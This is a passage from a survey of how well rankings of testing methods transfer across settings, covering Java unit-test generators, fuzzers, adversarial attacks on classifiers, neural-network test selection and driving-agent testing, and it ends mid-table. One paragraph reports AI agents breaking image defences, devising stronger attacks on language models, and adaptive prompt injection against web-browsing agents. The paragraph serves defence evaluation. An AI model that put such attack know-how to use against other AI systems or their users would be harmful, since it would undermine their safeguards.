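- *Whole-suite search with archive* (WSA) evolves entire sets of tests, scores each set by its combined distance from all uncovered branches, and stores the best tests it finds along the way.
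- *MOSA* (Many-Objective Sorting Algorithm) evolves individual tests towards all uncovered branches at once, favouring the closest test to each.
- *DynaMOSA* works like MOSA but takes up a nested branch only after covering the branch that leads to it.
- *MIO* (Many Independent Objective) keeps a small population for each branch, concentrates on branches where it is making progress, and explores less as time runs out.

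### A map of 1,098 Java classes

Neelofar and colleagues ran all six techniques in the same tool, EvoSuite, for two minutes per class and averaged the results of ten repeats. They took 832 classes from SF110, a collection of 110 open-source projects, and 266 from commons-collections, a Java library of containers such as lists and maps. They left out the simplest SF110 classes, which probably made the differences between techniques look larger than they would on a typical project.

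Average coverage would not show which classes each technique does well on, so the study used instance space analysis, which places the classes on a map. The study began with 76 features of each class, such as its length and how deeply its code is nested. It dropped features that duplicated others or had little relation to coverage, then kept the nine that together best predicted how well the techniques would do.

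The next step reduces the nine features to two coordinates. If $F$ holds the features of all the classes and $Y$ the coverage that each technique achieved, the method looks for matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ that minimise

$$\lVert F - BZ \rVert^2 + \lVert Y - CZ \rVert^2, \qquad Z = AF.$$

$Z$ holds each class's position on the map. The two terms measure the error when linear formulas predict the class's features and coverage from that position. A good map therefore puts classes with similar features and coverage close together.

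Finally, the analysis outlines each technique's footprint, the part of the map where it usually does well. A technique does well on a class if its coverage is within 5% of the best that any of the six achieved. The team also tried 1% and 3%, and chose 5% because it made the results easiest to predict. In the table below, area is the footprint's share of the whole map, density is its number of classes per unit of area relative to the map's average, and purity is the share of its classes on which the technique did well.

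| Technique | Area where good | Density | Purity | Area where best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOSA | 63.7% | 105.7% | 83.9% | 24.9% |
| DynaMOSA | 48.1% | 105.3% | 85.0% | 1.6% |
| WSA | 43.2% | 129.1% | 80.9% | 1.6% |
| MIO | 33.5% | 89.2% | 84.3% | 0.3% |
| Single-objective | 3.8% | 90.6% | 97.3% | 0% |
| Random testing | 1.3% | 128.9% | 94.4% | 0% |

Multiplying each footprint's area by its density gives the share of classes inside it, which is about 67% for MOSA, 56% for WSA and 51% for DynaMOSA. WSA's footprint therefore contains more classes than DynaMOSA's, even though it covers less area.

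The last column matters most to someone choosing a technique. MOSA is the only technique that is best over a sizeable region of the map. The other five together are best on 3.5% of it, and on more than 70% no technique is clearly best. In these results, the top technique therefore rarely changes from one class to another, and most of the variation is in the size of its lead.

On simple classes with shallow nesting and few complex methods, all six techniques reach high coverage, and Neelofar and colleagues conclude that random testing does as well as the sophisticated searches. Most of the container classes are of this kind. On classes that are still fairly simple but depend on many others, MOSA, DynaMOSA, WSA and MIO keep medium to high coverage, while random testing and the single-objective algorithm cover less. The hardest classes are long, depend on many others and contain many error-handling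 blocks. The same four techniques still do somewhat better than the other two on these classes, but none covers most of them well.

A researcher who tested only on containers might therefore find no winner, even though more demanding classes would show a clear one. The evidence for a tie on containers is weaker than the conclusion suggests. It comes from comparing coloured maps of coverage, and random testing's footprint holds only about 2% of all the classes, although containers make up 24%. Random testing may reliably match the best technique on only a small share of containers.

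The choice of benchmark can also change how the leading techniques rank. Neelofar and colleagues cite earlier comparisons by Annibale Panichella and colleagues in which DynaMOSA beat MOSA. DynaMOSA's special treatment of nested branches helps only in classes with deep nesting, and few classes on the map have it. MOSA also did well on containers that depend on many other classes, a region outside DynaMOSA's footprint.

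### Why searches tie on flat ground

These differences can be pictured as a search landscape, where each possible test is a point on the ground and the height at that point is the test's distance from covering a branch. The landscape for $x = 42$ is a valley with 42 at the bottom, so a search can move downhill to it. If the condition is a yes/no flag, such as `if (valid)`, every test that fails it has the same distance, so the ground is flat and the search has no slope to follow.

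Arcuri (2019), in *Many Independent Objective (MIO) Algorithm for Test Suite Generation*, built artificial programs with different landscapes and gave each algorithm 1,000 test runs. The order of the algorithms depended on the landscape:

- With a clear slope towards every target, MIO and MOSA performed about equally well, and both beat random search.
- With flat ground on one side of each target, MOSA was no better than random search once there were 30 targets, and covered almost none. MIO still covered about 20%.
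- With ground that sloped the wrong way on one side, random search beat both MIO and MOSA when there were few targets. Following the score led them away from the answer, while random search ignored it. With more than ten targets, MIO was ahead.
- With ten targets that tests could reach and at least 20 that they could not, MOSA and random search covered almost nothing. MIO, which gives up on targets where it makes no progress, covered nearly 80% of the reachable ones when there were 20 impossible ones.

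Whole-suite search did no better than random search in most of these experiments because its budget was too small. Its starting population contained about 1,250 random tests on average, so it used up its 1,000 runs before it could evolve anything. With 5,000 runs on three real numerical functions, it easily beat random search.

MIO came first or joint first on most of Arcuri's problems, but only fourth by area on the Java classes. Arcuri designed MIO to test programs with very many targets in little time, and ordinary Java classes are a different kind of system.

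To see what real landscapes look like, Sahin and colleagues studied 23 web services with EvoMaster, a tool that generates system-level tests, which send requests to a running service instead of calling its code directly. For each branch, they compared MIO with a random walk, which keeps mutating a test whether or not the score improves. Each algorithm had 30 runs of 1,000 steps. The study left out branches that neither algorithm ever covered and sorted the other 7,029 by whether each algorithm covered them in at least half of its runs. The last column gives the longest stretch of the random walk over which the score did not change.

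| Which algorithm succeeded | Branches | Longest flat stretch, share of walk |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1,429 | 65% |
| Only MIO | 1,047 | 92% |
| Only the random walk | 116 | 64% |
| Neither | 4,437 | 98% |

On 83% of the branches, the two algorithms both succeeded or both failed by this standard. The random walk won on fewer than 2%. Over half of the branches belong to one service, the grammar checker LanguageTool. Both algorithms usually failed on its branches, so the share of hard branches would be lower on a typical service. The 50% threshold also hides smaller differences. On LanguageTool's yes/no conditions, for example, MIO succeeded in 14% of runs and the random walk in 3%, but both count as failures.

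Sahin and colleagues attribute most flat regions of the fitness landscape to yes/no flags and checks for missing values. These regions reduce a search's advantage but do not always remove it. On yes/no conditions, MIO had a higher success rate than the random walk in 20 of the 23 services, presumably because MIO returns to tests that at least reached the condition, while the random walk moves away from them.

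Sahin and colleagues found much flatter landscapes than the 2020 study of unit tests they were replicating. For hard branches, the longest flat stretch averaged 98% of the walk, compared with 52% for unit tests. One reason is that a request runs only the code behind one address of the service, so most branches score zero at any given step. Another of the six landscape measures differed so sharply between the studies that the team could not rule out an error in one study, but the other measures also suggest flatter landscapes.

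On whole services, MIO covered 47% of lines on average and the random walk covered 31%. MIO led on every service but one, where the random walk covered 74.5% to MIO's 71.7%, a difference too consistent to be chance. Sahin and colleagues caution that they did not set up a fair comparison, since tests varied in how many requests they sent. But this doesn't explain the random walk's lead, because it sent fewer requests than MIO on that service.

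### Fuzzers, coverage and bugs

Fuzzers run a program on many mutated inputs, such as damaged files, and watch for crashes. Many save inputs that reach new code and mutate those further. Their rankings also depend on whether their scores on a benchmark differ enough to rank them. In *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (2023), the leading fuzzer came first on 23 of 38 coverage benchmarks. On one benchmark, the best fuzzer's coverage score was about twice the worst fuzzer's, but on the image library libjpeg, every fuzzer reached at least 98% of the winner's score.

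Unlike the unit-test generators, fuzzers often rank differently from one program to another. *Explainable Fuzzer Evaluation* (Wolff, Böhme and Roychoudhury, 2022) describes a comparison of 11 fuzzers on 23 programs, run on Google's FuzzBench platform. Most of the fuzzers had an average rank between 4.5 and 6.5, but individual programs often had clear winners.

The starting inputs can change how fuzzers rank, even on a single program. Wolff and colleagues ran four fuzzers on lcms, a colour-management library. When the fuzzers started from inputs that LibFuzzer had generated, they ranked AFL++, Entropic, AFL, LibFuzzer. When they started from inputs that AFL had generated, they ranked Entropic, LibFuzzer, AFL++, AFL. Three of the six pairs changed places, so Kendall's tau between the two rankings is zero. The probability that a run of AFL would beat a run of LibFuzzer fell from 85% to below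 1%, probably because a fuzzer gains little from inputs it could have found itself.

A fuzzer's rank also depends on whether it is scored by code coverage or by bugs found. In *UNIFUZZ* (2020), a platform for evaluating fuzzers, the rank correlation between lines covered and bugs found was mostly below 0.60. For *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) tested ten fuzzers on 24 programs, running each fuzzer 20 times for 23 hours, and reduced 341,595 bug reports to 235 distinct bugs. Coverage and bugs found had an average correlation of 0.91, but the correlation between the fuzzers' rankings on the two measures was only 0.50. When two fuzzers differed significantly on both measures, coverage and bugs favoured different fuzzers on some programs, usually 10% to 20% of them.

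The two correlations are compatible because they measure different things. The 0.91 includes measurements from throughout each run, and any fuzzer covers more code and finds more bugs the longer it runs, so this correlation is little help in judging which fuzzer is ahead.

In *In Bugs We Trust?*, Madadi, Lee and colleagues (2026) checked how well rankings of fuzzers by the bugs they find agree with one another. They randomly split the programs in a benchmark suite into halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half, and averaged the Spearman correlation between the two rankings over thousands of splits. They used data from FuzzBench and from Magma, a suite of programs with known bugs deliberately added.

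| Rankings compared | FuzzBench | Magma |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage on one half, coverage on the other | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs on one half, bugs on the other | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage on one half, bugs on the other | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Coverage on one program, coverage on another | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Bugs on one program, bugs on another | 0.07 | 0.18 |

On FuzzBench, coverage on one half of the programs predicted the bug ranking on the other half better than the bugs found on the first half did. Bugs are rare, so a few lucky finds can reorder the fuzzers. The correction for unreliable scores that Chang and colleagues used on jailbreaks raises Magma's 0.61 to $0.61/\sqrt{0.78 \times 0.60} = 0.89$. For FuzzBench it gives slightly more than 1, which is possible only because the inputs are estimates. Most of the apparent conflict between coverage and bugs therefore comes from unstable bug rankings.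 Coverage still cannot show that a fuzzer detects the bugs in the code it reaches, and *SoK* (2024), a review of fuzzing evaluations, recommends reporting both.

The last two rows are the relevant ones for a team with one new program. A Spearman correlation of 0.31 means that roughly 60% of pairs of fuzzers keep their order from one program to another, compared with 50% by chance. When fuzzers are ranked by bugs found, their order on one FuzzBench program is almost no help in predicting their order on the next. Part of the reason is that Madadi and colleagues break ties at random, which pulls the correlation towards zero when several fuzzers find the same number of bugs. Averaging over many programs cancels out the peculiarities of each one, so an average ranking can be highly repeatable and still be a poor guide to a particular program.

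### Predicting the best method from a program's features

The computer scientist John Rice addressed this difficulty in 1976 with what is now the standard statement of the algorithm selection problem. Instead of using the average winner everywhere, measure some features $f(x)$ of the new problem $x$ and choose the algorithm with the best predicted performance:

$$S(f(x)) = \arg\max_{a} \hat{y}(a, f(x)).$$

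Here $\hat{y}(a, f(x))$ is the performance that a model trained on earlier problems predicts for algorithm $a$ from the features $f(x)$. This is useful only if measuring the features takes less effort than trying every algorithm, and if the features predict differences between algorithms.

Most of the nine features on the Java map mainly show how hard a class is to test. The number of other classes a class depends on has the strongest correlation with coverage, at −0.54 for MOSA and −0.57 for random testing. For each of the nine features, the correlations for any two techniques differ by at most 0.09. Correlations do not show how steeply coverage falls, so a feature could still reduce one technique's coverage much more than another's, and dependence on other classes seems to do this to random testing. But choosing a technique for each class can gain little over always using MOSA if the others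 are best on only 3.5% of the map.

Fuzzers offer more to gain, because they change places more often. Wolff and colleagues predict each fuzzer's rank with a regression that gives every fuzzer its own slope for each feature. With a single feature $x$, such as program size, the prediction for fuzzer $i$ is $r_i = a_i + b_i x$, and two fuzzers change places at

$$x^* = \frac{a_2 - a_1}{b_1 - b_2}.$$

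Program features affected the ranks of the four fuzzers differently. LibFuzzer ranked worse on larger programs and AFL++ ranked better, while Entropic's rank depended little on any measured feature. A team that knows only that its program is large therefore has some reason to prefer AFL++ to LibFuzzer. The experiment included 264 day-long runs of each fuzzer but only 11 programs, so the estimated effect of program size is based on 11 sizes.

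## Ranking attacks and test-selection methods on neural-network classifiers

A neural-network classifier runs much the same code on every input, so testers learn little about whether its answers are right by covering its branches. They instead look directly for inputs it gets wrong, using attacks or test-selection methods.

An attack starts from an input that the classifier gets right, such as a photo of a cat, and searches for a small change that makes the answer wrong. The altered photo is called an adversarial example. Nobody needs to label it, because slightly changing the pixel values doesn't change what the photo shows.

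Test selection starts from a large pool of new, unlabelled inputs. The classifier gives an answer for each, but finding the wrong answers requires labels, and labelling thousands of inputs takes too much expert time. A test-selection method picks the few worth labelling.

### How AttackBench scores an attack

An attack is better if it needs a smaller change to make the model misclassify an image. For AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues record the smallest successful change each attack finds for each image, then plot the share of images the model still classifies correctly when the attack may change them by up to $\varepsilon$. The curve starts at the model's ordinary accuracy $\rho$ and falls as $\varepsilon$ grows. It falls faster for a stronger attack, leaving a smaller area $A_a$ under the curve.

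The best results of all the attacks together give a combined curve. The area under it is $A_*$, and it reaches zero at a change of size $\varepsilon_0$, where the measurement of both areas stops. The local optimality of attack $a$ on one model is

$$\xi_a = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_a}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_*}.$$

Suppose a model classifies three images correctly, and the smallest changes that any attack found to fool it are 2, 4 and 6. Then $\rho = 1$, $\varepsilon_0 = 6$ and $A_* = 4$, the average of the three. Another attack needs changes of 2, 5 and 8. The 8 counts as 6, so $A_a = 13/3$ and the attack scores $(6 - 13/3)/(6 - 4) = 0.83$. Its success rate would depend on the limit set on the size of the changes. With a limit of 5, it succeeds on two images, as many as all the attacks combined. With a limit of 4, it succeeds on only one, while the attacks combined still succeed on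 two.

AttackBench ranks attacks by global optimality, the average of these scores over all the models. An attack can score 1 and still be far from the true optimum if every attack in the benchmark fails to find a small change that would have worked.

### Which attacks lead, and on which models

The benchmark covers 20 attacks in 102 implementations, because several software libraries have their own versions of the same attack. Five of the nine models were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and the other four on ImageNet, a set of larger photographs. Every attack could make up to 2,000 passes through the model per image.

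Cinà and colleagues rank the attacks separately for four measures of the size of a change: the number of values changed ($\ell_0$), the sum of the changes ($\ell_1$), the straight-line distance ($\ell_2$) and the largest single change ($\ell_\infty$). The same attack came first on both datasets for three of the measures, with σ-zero leading for $\ell_0$, DDN for $\ell_2$ and a version of APGD for $\ell_\infty$. For $\ell_1$, PDPGD and APGD swapped first and second place. The five $\ell_0$ attacks kept the same order except that the last two swapped, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.8.

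The agreement is less impressive for the other three measures because the team saved computing time by leaving some implementations that had done poorly on CIFAR-10 out of the ImageNet runs. Those implementations had no chance to rank higher on ImageNet.

Results on single models vary more than the averages. The table gives the local optimality scores, in per cent, of five $\ell_2$ attacks on the CIFAR-10 models. If an attack has several implementations, the table uses the same one for every model.

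| Attack | No defence | Certified defence | Training against unseen attacks | k-winners-take-all | Training with augmented data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 |
| APGD | 97.9 | 81.1 | 96.6 | 92.8 | 96.0 | 92.9 |
| Targeted APGD | 98.9 | 78.6 | 92.0 | 93.9 | 97.5 | 92.2 |
| ALMA | 98.9 | 82.8 | 62.5 | 37.6 | 98.4 | 76.0 |
| FAB | 96.9 | 86.1 | 97.4 | 1.2 | 95.6 | 75.4 |

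On the first and fifth models, all five attacks score within three points of each other, so the choice of attack hardly matters. On the k-winners-take-all model, their scores range from 1.2% to 93.9%. This defence keeps only the strongest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the input can then make the output jump, so the gradient no longer reliably shows which small changes would push the model towards an error. All five attacks depend on gradients, but FAB and ALMA performed much worse than the others.

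A team that chose ALMA because it won on the fifth model would have scored 37.6% here, while the best implementation of any attack scored 95.8%, a selection regret of 58 points. This one model also affects the averages enough that, without it, FAB would be second of the five instead of last.

The $\ell_\infty$ ranking has a more consistent winner. A version of APGD came first on all five CIFAR-10 models. FAB was within two points of it on four of them but scored 0.6% on the fifth, the k-winners-take-all model.

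An attack's rank can also depend on which implementation is used. On CIFAR-10, the original $\ell_\infty$ code for APGD averaged 97.5%, slightly more than the version in the AdvLib library. On ImageNet, the original scored 39.1% and AdvLib's version 97%. By default, the two versions try to increase different loss functions. A third version, in the ART library, scored 26% on CIFAR-10 under $\ell_1$, compared with 90.9% for the original, because it restarts more often and uses up its budget.

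Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, return to the same experiments without adding attacks or models. They name σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD as the attacks that consistently perform best, and warn that a poor implementation can make a weak model look robust enough to certify. They also present an online leaderboard that can add a new attack without rerunning the old ones, since only the combined curve and the scores need recalculating.

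### Why AutoAttack combined four attacks

Researchers knew well before AttackBench that some attacks fail on particular models. To address this, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks on every model and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. The four attacks are FAB, two versions of APGD, and Square, a random search that uses no gradients.

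AutoAttack combines several attacks because any single attack can fail badly on a model where another works, and because two attacks with similar success rates may succeed on different images. On 49 models with published defences, it brought accuracy below the published figure for all but one, and by more than 10 percentage points for 13.

Their results support the first reason much more strongly. One defended model kept 89% accuracy under untargeted APGD but 0% under targeted APGD. In its worst case, untargeted APGD left accuracy 89 points higher than the best of the four attacks did. The equivalent gap was 70 points for Square, 59 for FAB and under 12 for targeted APGD. But in the main results, the four attacks together never lowered accuracy by more than 2.2 points beyond the best single attack, so nearly all the benefit of running four came from not having to know in advance which would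 work.

The order of attacks can also change with the dataset. Square was the best attack, or tied for best, on all nine models trained to read handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset). On 28 CIFAR-10 models with the same measure of change, it came last of the four attacks on 21 and first on only one. AttackBench could not have revealed this reversal because it covers only gradient-based attacks and has no digit models.

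Square was the strongest attack on only one CIFAR-10 model, which used the k-winners-take-all defence. Square cut the model's accuracy from 79% to 20%, while FAB did not lower it at all. Two separate studies found FAB almost useless against this defence, so its failure is unlikely to be an accident of one experiment.

### Attacks designed for a single defence

A ranked list contains only attacks that already exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argued that anyone proposing a defence should also test it against an adaptive attack, one designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works.

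By 2020 most researchers were trying to test defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a specific defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose 13 defences from leading conferences. The designers of almost all of these had already tested them with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues still substantially reduced the accuracy of all 13, using well-known techniques. They group their methods under six strategies, such as attacking the whole defence instead of leaving parts out, or replacing a gradient search with one that needs no gradients. They used no single strategy on more than seven of the 13 defences.

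Designers of new defences commonly made the mistake of testing them with an unchanged attack that had broken an earlier defence. They were in effect relying on rank transfer, which did not hold. Selection regret would not have exposed the problem, because it compares the chosen attack only with others on the list. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a partial remedy in RobustBench, a leaderboard of more than 120 defended models. The leaderboard lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the best known estimate from any attack.

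AI agents have automated some adaptive attacks, although Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that such attacks cannot be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could break published image defences without human help. The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of defences written as exercises and 37% of those from real research code. The published logs cover models from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 3.7, so these scores date from early 2025 and probably understate what agents can do now. More recently, *Claudini* reported that agents had devised algorithms that outperform existing attacks on language models. Researchers who test defences for web-browsing agents also refine their attacks separately for each defence, as in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026).

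When an agent can design a new attack for each defence, a team has to choose an agent as well as an attack, and a ranking of agents may not transfer either. In an earlier version of the *AutoAdvExBench* study, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) reported that one agent broke 75% of the exercises and 13% of the real defences, while an agent with a stronger model broke 54% and 21%. A team that relied on the exercises would have chosen the agent that broke fewer real defences, although the eight-point difference on those defences may be partly due to chance.

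### Choosing which inputs to label

Test-selection methods have a further complication, because people label inputs for different purposes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, compared 15 methods on three goals:

- *Fault detection:* the selected inputs should include as many of the model's errors as possible.
- *Performance estimation:* the model's accuracy on the selected inputs should be close to its accuracy on the whole pool.
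- *Retraining:* training the model further on the selected inputs should improve it as much as possible on the rest.

The study used 13 models, which take images, text or Android apps as input. Some classify digits, film reviews or malware, and others predict a car's steering angle from a camera image. Besides the original test data, the team built pools in which half the inputs came from a shifted source. The five kinds of shift were corruption such as blur, adversarial changes, apps from later years, similar data from another source, and altered class frequencies. That made 30 settings, 22 of them classification tasks. Ten methods ran on all 30 settings, and five ran only on the classification tasks. Each method was tested with budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200 labels, for a total of 1,640 scenarios.

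The next table gives the best average result for each goal. Fault-detection figures are the number of errors found among 125 labelled inputs, the average budget. The other figures are percentage points of accuracy, which for steering means one minus the typical error.

| Goal | Task | Best on average | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault detection | Classification | DSA, 105.1 | DeepGini 59.1, random choice 15.6 |
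| Fault detection | Steering | Neuron coverage, 66.1 | Random choice 38.3 |
| Performance estimation (error) | Classification | Random choice, 1.97 | STD 2.16, GD 2.19, DSA 73.07 |
| Performance estimation (error) | Steering | Random choice, 1.60 | EST 1.95, neuron coverage 20.01 |
| Retraining (gain) | Classification | KMNC, 4.37 | GD 4.31, PACE 4.15, DSA −0.28 |
| Retraining (gain) | Steering | PACE, 5.25 | STD 5.24 |

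DSA selects inputs close to the boundary between two classes, as measured by the network's internal activity. DeepGini selects the inputs on which the model is least certain. Neuron coverage and its finer-grained variant KMNC select inputs to activate as much of the network as possible. STD and GD pick inputs that differ from one another, PACE takes representatives from clusters of similar inputs, and EST samples adaptively.

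DSA is by far the best method for finding errors in classifiers. It was in the top statistical group in 21 of the 22 classification settings, meaning that no other method did clearly better. It is also the worst at estimating the classifiers' accuracy, because estimation needs a typical sample and DSA selects one full of errors. If 105 of 125 labelled inputs are errors, the estimated accuracy is 16%, while the models' true accuracy averaged 86%.

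This conflict affects the whole ranking. The order of the 15 methods by how many distinct faults they found is nearly the reverse of their order by how accurately they estimated performance, with a Kendall's tau of −0.78. The figure is approximate because five of the methods have averages over fewer settings.

A method's intended purpose did not reliably predict where it did well. Four of the methods came from research on performance estimation, but random selection beat all of them at that task on classifiers. One of them, EST, was off by 22.7 points, perhaps partly because of how the estimates were scored. A method that deliberately picks many inputs that the classifier gets wrong can still give a fair estimate if the calculation accounts for how likely the method was to pick each input. Zhang and colleagues define the estimate as the accuracy on the selected inputs, which would penalise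 EST unless they made such an adjustment. On classifiers, retraining with MCP and DAT, the two methods designed only for that purpose, gained 2.85 and 4.01 points, less than retraining with KMNC, GD or PACE.

The retraining results give the least reason to prefer any one method. KMNC had the highest average gain on classifiers but was in the top statistical group in only two settings, while PACE was in that group in eight. On steering, PACE gained 40.7 points in the adversarial setting, which accounts for nearly all of its 5.25-point average over eight settings. STD rose from last place to first in the retraining ranking as the number of labels grew from 50 to 200, whereas the rankings for the other two goals barely changed.

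### A change of data and a change of goal

Zhang and colleagues found no clear change in the methods' relative performance across the five kinds of shift. For example, when they tested one digit classifier on the original data, DSA found the most errors, followed by DeepGini, entropy (another measure of uncertainty), MCP and EST. The same five led after a change in class frequencies and after the team mixed in images from another handwriting dataset. Only DeepGini and entropy, which were almost level, changed places.

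A ranking of methods can therefore hold when the data change but not when the goal does. A team that wants to find a classifier's errors can reasonably keep using DSA when the data change. If the team instead wants to estimate the classifier's accuracy, it should choose inputs at random rather than use DSA.

Rankings did not always hold when the type of task or data changed, which is a bigger change than a shift within one dataset. Neuron coverage found far more errors than random choice on steering, but only about half as many on classification (8.6 against 15.6). All the steering results come from driving images, so the difference could come from the task, the data or both.

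The choice of what to count as a fault can also make the order depend on the data. Many errors may have the same cause, so Zhang and colleagues also grouped similar errors and counted each group as one fault. To check the groups, they retrained models on most of the errors in one group. Accuracy on the rest of that group rose by 67 to 87 points on average, depending on the dataset, compared with 16 to 32 points on other groups. Here are the average numbers of groups that four methods found on the original, unshifted data:

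| Method | Digit images, three models | Film reviews, four models |
|---|---|---|
| DSA | 10.7 | 2.2 |
| DeepGini | 9.7 | 2.7 |
| Random choice | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| DAT | 0.4 | 6.9 |

On digits, DSA found the most groups of errors and DAT the fewest, but on film reviews the order of all four methods was reversed. DSA still found the most errors on the reviews, about 120 from the 125 inputs it selected, but they fell into only about two groups. DAT found about 33 errors in seven groups. DSA is therefore the best choice on both datasets for finding the most errors, but for finding different faults to fix, DSA is the best choice on the digits and DAT on the reviews.

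## Testing driving systems and reinforcement-learning agents

A classifier gives one answer per image, but a driving system makes a long series of decisions, and each one changes what its cameras show next. Testers therefore run the system in a simulator, through scenarios that the testing method generates. A scenario might specify a road, a starting speed and the moment when a pedestrian steps out. The test counts as a failure if the car crashes or breaks a rule. Most methods also score how close the car came to failing, for example by its smallest distance from the pedestrian, and search for scenarios that bring the car closer to failing.

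Some of the systems tested in this research are agents that learned to drive or walk through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Some testing methods also use reinforcement learning to find ways to make other systems fail.

### A lead that came from counting collisions differently

In 2023 Haq, Shin and Briand presented MORLOT, a testing method that combines reinforcement learning with a search for violations of many requirements. While a driving system follows a route, MORLOT controls the car ahead, a pedestrian and the weather to try to make the system break six requirements, such as staying in its lane and not hitting the car ahead. For each requirement, MORLOT keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each situation, and the reward rises as a violation gets closer. At every step, it selects the unbroken requirement closest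 to violation and picks an action from that requirement's table. Haq and colleagues reported that MORLOT beat both random testing and earlier search methods.

Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated the comparison of MORLOT with random testing. They kept the driving system (TransFuser), the simulator (CARLA), the three routes and the four-hour budget, but doubled the number of runs to 20 per method on each route. In the published code, they found an initially undocumented setting that changed how random testing counted failures. By default, random testing counted a collision only when the calculated distance between two objects reached zero. The simulator's collision sensors often detected a crash while that distance was still slightly above zero. MORLOT's code counted these crashes, but random testing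 with the default setting did not.

The table gives the average number of violations per run.

| Route | MORLOT | Random, with sensors | Random, without sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

Random testing recorded no collisions with the car ahead in any of its 60 runs without the sensors, but 9.2 per run on the left turn alone with them. Giamattei and colleagues reproduced MORLOT's original lead over random testing with the default setting. That lead came from a difference in how collisions were counted. When both methods were held to the same count, the team found no significant difference in how many requirements they violated or how quickly.

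MORLOT also had little chance to learn, because it rarely met the same situation twice. It described each situation by 19 numbers, most of them continuous, and treated any tiny difference as a new situation, so its tables grew at almost every step. It also wasted time trying to cause collisions with fixed objects such as road signs. These collisions almost never happened, but the car often passed close enough to a sign for MORLOT to receive a high reward.

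### A better method that lost on one route

Giamattei and colleagues then replaced the tables with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the reward for each action and can apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones. They also gave it a single goal, to make TransFuser hit the car ahead. DQN caused about twice as many of these collisions as random testing on the straight route and the right turn, but fewer on the left turn. All three differences were statistically significant. The table-based method was still no better than random testing when it had only this one goal.

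DQN's reward may explain the reversal. DQN earned a small reward at every step for keeping the two cars close, so it learned to steer the car ahead towards TransFuser's car. On the straight route and the right turn, this also drove the car ahead into roadside obstacles, where it stopped with its tail in the lane and TransFuser hit it. The left turn has an obstacle straight ahead of the starting point. Random steering commands tend to cancel out, so under random testing the car ahead usually drove straight into that obstacle and blocked the lane, whereas DQN steered it away from the obstacle.

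The driving system was the same on all three routes, so the ranking reversed between test scenarios, not between systems. The reversal still matters for choosing a method, because a team that had tried DQN only on the other two routes would have expected it to perform best on the left turn.

Which method performs better can also depend on the measure of success. *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested another driving system, Interfuser, on six roads in CARLA. It compared a learning method that adds several goals into one reward with one that keeps the goals separate. Keeping them separate tended to produce more violations, while adding them together produced more severe ones. The methods' relative performance also depended on which goals the researchers combined and, to a lesser extent, on the road.

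### MDPFuzz with and without its main feature

MDPFuzz, which Pang and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a fuzzer for agents that make a series of decisions. It starts the agent from many random situations, keeps a pool of them and mutates those in which a small change greatly changes the agent's reward. A mutated situation joins the pool if the agent earned less reward than before or passed through states that are unusual according to a statistical model. Pang and colleagues reported that using this model, which they call coverage guidance, helped the fuzzer find more failures.

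Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found serious bugs in the original MDPFuzz code. In one of the four test problems, the fuzzer's pool of test cases stored the situation at the end of each run instead of the start, so many later tests began after the agent had already failed or finished. After fixing the bugs, they ran the fuzzer with and without coverage guidance for equal time. It found more failures without guidance on three of the four problems, and more with guidance on CARLA.

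They then rewrote both versions from the published description, added three problems and a comparison with random testing, and gave each method 5,000 tests. The simpler version now found at least as many failures as the full one on all seven problems, and 33% more on CARLA, where the full version had previously been ahead. Switching to a fixed number of tests is unlikely to explain this reversal, because it should favour the full version, which spends extra time on its statistical model. The new code may explain it, or it may be chance, since each CARLA result comes from only three runs.

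Both versions beat random testing on six of the seven problems. On the seventh, which involves landing a spacecraft, all three methods tied. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspected that the failures were spread evenly over the starting conditions, which would give a guided search no pattern to follow. But they checked four million starting conditions and found the failures were clustered, so the tie remains unexplained.

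### Five fuzzers and random testing in three environments

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared an updated MDPFuzz with four newer fuzzers and random testing. QDFuzz looks for crashes that involve different behaviour, and G-Model generates scenarios with a diffusion model. CureFuzz uses a neural network to favour unfamiliar scenarios, and SeqDivFuzz cuts a test short if it resembles earlier ones.

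The experiments tested one agent in each of three environments. In MountainCar, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot crosses rough ground, and in CARLA, the agent drives through a town. Each method had five 12-hour runs. A crash counted only if a more reliable agent could complete the same scenario, so methods got no credit for impossible scenarios.

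The table shows the average number of distinct crashes, with the share of tests that produced one in brackets.

| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
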